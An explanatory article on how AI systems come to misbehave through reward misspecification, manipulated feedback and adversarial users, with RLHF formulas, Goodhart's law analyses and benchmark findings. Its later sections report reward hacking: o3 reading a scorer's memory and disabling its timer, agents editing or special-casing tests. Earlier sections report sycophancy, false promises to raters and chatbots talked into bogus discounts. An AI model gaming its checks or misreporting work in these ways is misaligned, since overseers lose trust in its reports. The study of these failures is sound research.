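# Reward misspecification, manipulated feedback and adversarial users: three ways AI systems come to misbehave

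## How AI systems are given objectives and learn from feedback

Reward misspecification, feedback manipulation and adversarial use are three ways an AI system can come to behave against its developers' wishes. In reward misspecification, developers train the system on a measure that does not match what they want. In feedback manipulation, the system or the people who rate it distort the ratings that the measure is based on. In adversarial use, a hostile user gets a finished system to do something its developers meant to prevent.

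Much of the recent research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text piece by piece, and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how likely each piece is. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict text from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders and the rights of plant breeders. Making such a model useful requires further training, which needs an objective.

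### What a company wants and what it can measure

An online retailer might put an assistant on its website to handle complaints and let customers rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The retailer wants customers to get correct answers and fair refunds, at a tolerable cost, and to come back. This is the *true objective*, which is what the designers or users actually want. Nobody measures it in full, and it may take weeks to find out whether a customer got a fair answer, if anyone finds out at all.

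So the retailer falls back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The thumbs are one proxy, and the share of conversations that end without a human stepping in is another. Companies already tie payment to the second. Intercom, a software firm, sells a customer-service assistant named Fin and charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more. Intercom therefore also charges when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. It deducts the charge, however, if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a request on Intercom's forum, a user of the product objected that silence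 is not a very safe sign of a solved problem, and that even a customer who confirms an answer may find out later that it was wrong.

The *reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. A proxy, such as a figure on a manager's dashboard, does not change the assistant by itself, but it becomes the reward, or part of it, when developers use it in training. Training changes the *policy*, which is how likely the system is to give each possible reply to each message. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, an assistant with a given policy might start a refund seven times in ten, ask for a photograph twice, and apologise and close the ticket once.

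In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true value of reply y to message x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy that training uses in its place. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ does not rank replies in the same order as r\*. If the retailer prefers a nine-minute conversation that ends in a refund to a one-minute conversation that ends in a dead link, a reward that ranks them the other way round is misspecified, even if it ranks most other pairs correctly. How much damage a few wrong rankings do depends on how strongly training optimizes the proxy.

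### From comparisons to a reward model

People can usually tell which of two replies to an angry customer is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. They also find comparing replies much easier than writing a good one themselves. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes use of this by training a policy on people's judgements of its outputs.

In the classic method, developers first train the assistant to imitate good answers, so that it responds to questions at all. Then they collect comparisons, in which the assistant writes two replies to the same message and a person picks one. They use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would rate a reply. Finally, the assistant writes many new replies, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies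 more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert puts the amounts at roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step. These numbers are small compared with the range of things people ask a chatbot, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each reply a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

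P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to a reply that starts the kettle refund and 1 point to a reply that only apologises. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that a rater will prefer the refund. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 points would give about 0.95.

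The training procedure fits the scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, it computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the refund and 1.31 if the rater picked the bare apology. The procedure adjusts the scores more when the loss is larger, to make the rater's choice more probable. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 10 points to both replies would leave every probability unchanged. The score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not guarantee that a reply is good. Lambert points out that both replies in a pair may be wrong, with the preferred one merely less so.

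Who makes the comparisons also matters. Developers of the best-known models buy many of their comparisons from professional workforces, who follow long written instructions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that such annotators may not share everyday users' priorities, which is a reason to learn from the users themselves. But users have a stake in the answer. A customer with a broken kettle gains when the assistant grants a refund, while a paid annotator neither gains nor loses. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote a message should also judge the replies to it. On a shop's website, the customer always does both. Having someone else judge the replies might discourage sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

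### Raising the score without straying too far

A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which people made their comparisons. If training simply maximised its score, the assistant could drift into odd replies that score well for no good reason. RLHF therefore usually maximises the score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model from which training started, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over replies that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under π and its probability under π₀. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀, so a large β keeps the assistant close to its starting point, while a small β gives it more freedom to raise its score.

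In the exact solution of this problem, the odds between any two replies A and B equal their odds in the starting model multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Suppose the starting model offers the refund nine times as often as it brushes the customer off, and the reward model wrongly scores the brush-off one point higher. With β at 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the refund remains more than three times as common. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the brush-off becomes about 2,400 times as common as the refund. A high β limits the effect of such errors, but it equally limits what the model learns from correct scores.

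Developers can also use simpler methods to achieve the same goal. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The term "preference tuning" covers all such methods.

### Training on thumbs and on automatic checks

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, while a comparison ranks two replies to the same message. In a comparison, the rater's bad mood or an awkward topic affects both replies, so these influences cancel out. A single rating has no second reply to correct for them, so a thumbs-down may reflect only the customer's annoyance at a late parcel.

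Users also rarely give thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues studied a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a message, and found that about 0.1% of messages had one. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a heart. The model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom send a heart when their request is refused. The retailer should expect the same when its assistant correctly rejects a refund claim. Han and colleagues combined the hearts with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and as they gave hearts more weight, the helpfulness score fell. Designers choose these weights, which shape the assistant as much as the ratings do.

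Another team at Meta concluded in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on its chatbots, that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended not to click the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but to click it when the concrete answer arrived, so the model trained on these clicks favoured wordy answers over useful questions. The ratio of good to bad ratings also varied with the type of conversation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type instead of judging the quality of the reply. The team kept these models only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. This is a milder use than direct training, but selecting replies, or whole versions of an assistant, by user ratings still gives those ratings some influence over what customers eventually see.

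In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the rater, returning 1 if the output passes a test and 0 if it fails. Developers use this method to train models on mathematics, where the program compares the final answer with the known one, and on software, where it runs the code against tests. The retailer could check whether the refund that the assistant quotes matches the sum in the order database. Lambert reports that many recipes for such training drop the KL penalty, partly because these rewards are less prone to the drift that the penalty guards against. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, because a program checks only the parts of an output it was written to test. For example, an assistant that quoted the right sum but invented the reason for it would still receive a reward of 1.

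### Learning from users and reading what they write

Once the assistant is on the website, its weights normally stay fixed. It still responds to the text it reads, including the customer's message, the conversation so far and the *system prompt* (standing instructions from the company). It may also read notes it saved from earlier chats. This text can change a reply completely without changing the model.

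OpenAI changed both ChatGPT's system prompt and its weights in April 2025, after an update made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff first edited the system prompt, which the model reads as part of its input, late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours.

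AI systems usually learn from users between versions. According to the product page for Fin, Intercom trains its models on past conversations, with identifying details removed and some customers excluded, and then releases the result as a new version. A customer's rating therefore does not change the current assistant but may help change the next one. A few systems learn while in use. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns this way from user feedback, and BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from 2022, was designed to learn continually. The distinction matters when assessing misuse because ratings that enter training can affect every customer of the next version, while text that a model only reads affects that conversation or others that reuse the same text.

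### Where the three failures enter

Suppose the retailer equates quick service with good service and adds speed of closure to the reward. Training then favours any reply that closes tickets fast, whether it is excellent or only sends the customer to a help page. This can happen even if every rating is honest and every customer polite, because the designer chose the wrong measure. The industry already faces this risk, since VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained a model by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. If such training counted every customer who left silently as a success, it would reward replies that make people give up. Intercom told VentureBeat that its training also teaches the model to distinguish a solved problem from a customer who is still frustrated. The 8.6% gain it advertises for the successor model is in confirmed resolutions, which exclude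 customers who left silently.

Suppose the reward is the customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the assistant sometimes adds that refunds go through faster after a thumbs-up. This is false, but customers click, and training makes the line more common. The system is then influencing its raters, though nobody planned it. Raters can also distort the feedback themselves. If a ring of resellers approves every reply that waives the return deadline, the next version may learn to waive it for everybody. These cases overlap with reward misspecification, because a rating that a system can raise with a false promise was never a perfect proxy. The remedy may still differ, since the retailer would have to protect the way it collects ratings as well as reconsider what it measures.

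In the third failure, a user talks the finished assistant into something absurd, which can happen without flawed ratings or further training. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* page records that in December 2023 a prankster got a car dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and to call the deal legally binding. It was not binding, and Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the vendor shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. The vendor's chief executive maintained that most trolls had failed to get the chatbot off its script. A more expensive case surfaced on social media in February 2026. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how a customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled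 the order and refunded the deposit.

A chatbot can make an absurd or costly promise without anyone tricking it. Hinojosa also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held Air Canada liable. The wording of that promise looks much like that of the Tahoe promise, even though the airline's customer asked an honest question and the Tahoe user set out to trick the chatbot. Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as misalignment.

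## Why maximising an imperfect measure can defeat its purpose

Pushing a proxy higher does not always bring more of what it stands for. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Schools, firms and AI developers all use imperfect measures as targets and often get something worth having, so the law's popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong if taken literally. Researchers have therefore tried to work out when optimising a proxy stops helping and starts to do harm.

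### Defining a hackable reward

Wang and colleagues call the difference between a reply's true value and its proxy value, r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), the *proxy gap*. A gap does no harm by itself, since a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards replies with higher r̃ and lower r\*. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. A single score combines truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different replies can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

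Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares whole policies instead of single replies. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting somewhat less. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

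Two policies, π and π′, can be such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy then gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because any plan that cleans more of the two counted rooms also cleans at least as many rooms in total.

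The proxy is safe only when the robot makes a fixed choice to clean or leave each room. If the robot can choose at random, as a language model does, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, every week, earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every week and the attic nine weeks out of ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the worse plan scores higher on the proxy.

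Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When policies can mix their actions in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces in the space of those frequencies. The surfaces for two different rewards cross, and near any crossing there are policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. The result still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of chance. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful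 unhackable proxies always exist.

Nearly every realistic proxy is hackable under this definition, including every reward model trained on human ratings. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which makes the proxy hackable under the definition, but nobody expects a robot learning to wash dishes to discover that policy. Hackability shows only that harm is possible, and the likelihood of harm depends on which policies training reaches and what the proxy's errors look like.

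### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy diverges from a goal when the proxy is optimised. In the *regressional* version, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

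In the *extremal* version, selection leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between readings and damage that held on ordinary days fails in a storm.

The *causal* version arises when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a reward model may then learn to favour length, so that selecting for its score yields longer answers that are no better.

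The *adversarial* version requires a second party with its own aims. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With an AI system, the second party may be a user, a rater or the system itself. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their measurements might not apply to systems that can.

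The distinction matters in practice because measuring more precisely reduces the regressional effect but would not have stopped people from breeding cobras for the bounty.

### Picking the best of 100 answers

The regressional effect is the mildest of the four and is easy to calculate. Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus noise. Quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

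The variances of quality and noise add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Since quality and noise vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, and the winner's expected quality is only about 1.8.

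Selection still helped, since an answer picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. But the winner's score is twice its quality, and a perfect measure would have found an answer with a quality of about 2.5. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the winner's expected score rises to 5.4 and its expected quality to 2.7, so more selection still improves quality, but the gap between score and quality grows. Selection is less effective when the scores are noisier. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a score of about 5.6 and a quality of only 1.1.

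In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality. A designer who knows that share can scale the scores down and avoid disappointment. But this does not improve the choice, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the same answer with the highest score.

### When errors are occasionally enormous

These results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), so huge values occasionally occur. If the sum of two such quantities is very large, it is probably because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

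If the noise in the best-of-100 example came instead from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, an answer that scored 3 would have an expected quality of about 1.0. The expected quality would fall to 0.8 at a score of 5, 0.4 at 10 and 0.2 at 20. Beyond a score of about 3, a higher score would be evidence of a worse answer, because quality almost never reaches 10 but noise sometimes does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

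RLHF guards against such errors with a penalty on the new policy's KL divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model's replies exceed a score of x with probability 1/x³. A new policy could raise the share of replies that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand and leave everything else nearly unchanged. The average score would rise by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the share of replies that score above a million to one in a million would also add at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−x), raising either share to the same level would produce a KL divergence of about 1.

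Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow a policy to earn an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no penalty, even though nearly all its replies are the ones the starting model would give, and so no better. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, but do not expect ordinary training with a fixed penalty to produce one. They think the danger is greater when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a set value, because the most efficient way to raise the score further is then to make rare hacks more extreme. If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound.

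To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for inputs that would fool the larger model. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

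Light tails alone do not make a proxy safe. Gao and colleagues found that true performance fell as training against a reward model continued, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depended on quality. They construct a case in which scores are right on average at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1, are scored with error. Very high scores then come more often from mediocre answers that were overrated than from good answers that were scored accurately, so even above a very high threshold, nearly every answer is mediocre. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account of this problem without assuming that errors are independent of quality.

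### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also be free of noise and still omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, in which an AI system pursues an objective that covers only some of those attributes. The system diverts resources from the attributes its objective omits to the ones it includes.

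Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward only the first two because those are the easiest to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. But the proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, keeps rising until those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. By then the total has dropped to about 14.1, below where it started.

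The damage stops there because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero in this version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. It applies to worlds where moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as is typically so when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or requires giving up more of the others. In such a world, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. This happens with any optimisation method if optimisation continues for long enough, although early optimisation can help, as it did with the recommender.

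Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw two remedies from the model. One is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers what people currently care about most. This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

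If harm grew steadily with optimisation, developers could watch for it and stop in time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether developers would get any warning. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and some measured the right thing in too few places. The researchers also defined a true reward for each setting, so they could track it alongside the proxy.

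They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some threshold, where the agent's behaviour also visibly changed.

In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway drove faster, but the people in the stopped car could not move. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored political costs, and the larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection.

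The glucose case is less clear-cut, because whether an agent is hacking its reward depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Many people would call that a success. Later researchers made the opposite choice in a glucose simulation, treating health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

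Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, often strongly, but hacking still occurred. These proxies would have passed a check on ordinary behaviour. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector they reported did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. They chose the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The experiments show that good results from a weaker agent are poor evidence about a stronger one trained on the same reward.

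### Why many imperfect measures still work

Still, developers routinely train useful assistants on imperfect rewards. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty proxies caused no drop in the true reward. In Riverraid, for instance, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the more capable agents flew so well that they also scored more points.

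A definition that rules out nearly every proxy cannot explain these successes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes one based on how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. This behaviour is the *base policy*, which in RLHF is the model from which training starts. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation (r) with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy does not count.

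The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The more behaviour has changed, the weaker the evidence that a given rise in the proxy reflects a rise in the true reward.

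The usual KL penalty also limits change, but it compares only the policies' actions in each situation, not where those actions lead. Giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches. The table shows the true reward for each approach in the five settings where they compared them (higher is better).

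| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot trained by RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

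Every proxy led to hacking without a penalty and became useful with the χ² penalty, although the improvement for the chatbot was small. Each chatbot reply stands alone and doesn't affect later situations, so only the form of the penalty differs in that setting. The figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each case, which a designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to estimate. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found could also be hacked with enough training.

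*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition. It proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, meaning that a policy that maximises the proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is modest if the reference policy is poor.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which RLHF makes users better off when the learned reward matches true quality and the objective does not change over time. If the objective is uncertain or has several parts, training towards one fixed weighting makes the AI system less adaptable. If the learned reward is wrong, training can amplify the error. Gans generally favours training a system to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards, unless users would find it too hard to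 turn the predictions into good decisions. For the retailer, this would mean training the assistant to estimate whether a refund claim is genuine and keeping the refund rules separate, so that staff can change them without retraining the assistant.

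## Agents that cheat on written goals and automated tests

When a written rule or a program supplies the reward instead of human raters, training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designer never considered.

### The boat and the claw

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

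The agent could learn this behaviour in small steps. At first it steers almost at random and sometimes hits a target. Training makes moves that scored points more likely, so the agent hits targets more often. If the boat happens to turn back in the lagoon after the targets have reappeared, it scores again, so turning back becomes more likely too. Suppose a run to the finish takes two minutes and passes 40 targets, while one circle takes six seconds and hits three. Two minutes of circling hits 60 targets and earns a higher reward. Once the agent always circles, it stops visiting the rest of the course and gets no more practice at racing.

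In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) also describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but only hovered in front of it. The reward came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of short video clips. From the camera's angle, a claw between the lens and the ball looked like a claw holding the ball. Random movement sometimes put it there, people preferred those clips, the reward model scored them higher, and training made the pose more common. Grasping the ball is much harder and would have looked much the same, so it would have earned little extra reward. A written rule that checked whether the claw touched the ball would have prevented this, but written rules have gaps too, as the boat example shows.

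Neither agent had any concept of what its designers intended. METR is an organisation that tests new AI models. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts the boat with language models, which can describe what a user wants and still do something else.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A coding agent is a language model that can repeatedly read files, edit them and run commands until it decides that a task is finished. Its reward in training usually comes from automatic tests of its code. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to write the function that calculates refunds, and one test checks that a £40 kettle returned after ten days gets a refund of £40. The agent earns the same reward whether it writes a correct function, edits the test to accept any answer, or writes code that returns 40 for that kettle and nonsense for everything else, which programmers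 call special-casing. If the shop's software is public, the agent may also be able to earn that reward by downloading a fix that somebody has already published.

METR found more elaborate cheating by OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timer so that it seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were fine, so it did not always recognise them as cheating.

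### What the studies count

METR counted as cheating any attempt to raise a score by changing the scoring code, getting hold of existing answers or using some other loophole, even if the attempt failed. This included runs in which the agent tried to read an answer file that did not exist. Staff looked for improbably high scores or used another model to pick out suspicious runs, then read those runs. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, they found cheating in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates are probably higher. When METR tried both detection methods on runs by an older Claude model,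 the methods found five cheats in total, but only two were flagged by both.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without the need to judge transcripts by giving agents coding tasks they cannot pass honestly. A language model altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict their written descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong, so a function for finding prime numbers might have to report that 7 is not prime to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct check and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

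GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, but only 2.9% of those built from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counting how often a test had called their function and changing the answer accordingly. Cheating was the only way to pass these tasks, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work.

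In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, agents can solve every task honestly. A program checks the log of each run for actions such as reading the grader's data, faking an intermediate result or editing the scoring code. A run can therefore give a correct answer and still count as an exploit. In one case, o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, but it noticed an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. This took two steps instead of about eight. Its instructions had not forbidden this, and some people would call it resourceful. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

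*BAITBENCH* (2026) also offers agents optional shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, and reports reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. That is far above Thaman's highest figure, but the two benchmarks use different models, shortcuts and ways of judging a run, so comparing them shows little about whether cheating is becoming more common. The same caution applies to METR's finding, which Rogero cites from its risk report for February and March 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

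*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests, rather than by looking for cheating actions. The agent is given a specification and the visible tests, which each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

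Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical failure, a database program could join tables and could group records, but could not do both in the same query. That is ordinary bad engineering, and many people would not call it cheating. It still fits the broader idea of a misleading proxy, because a developer who saw only the visible tests would think the program worked.

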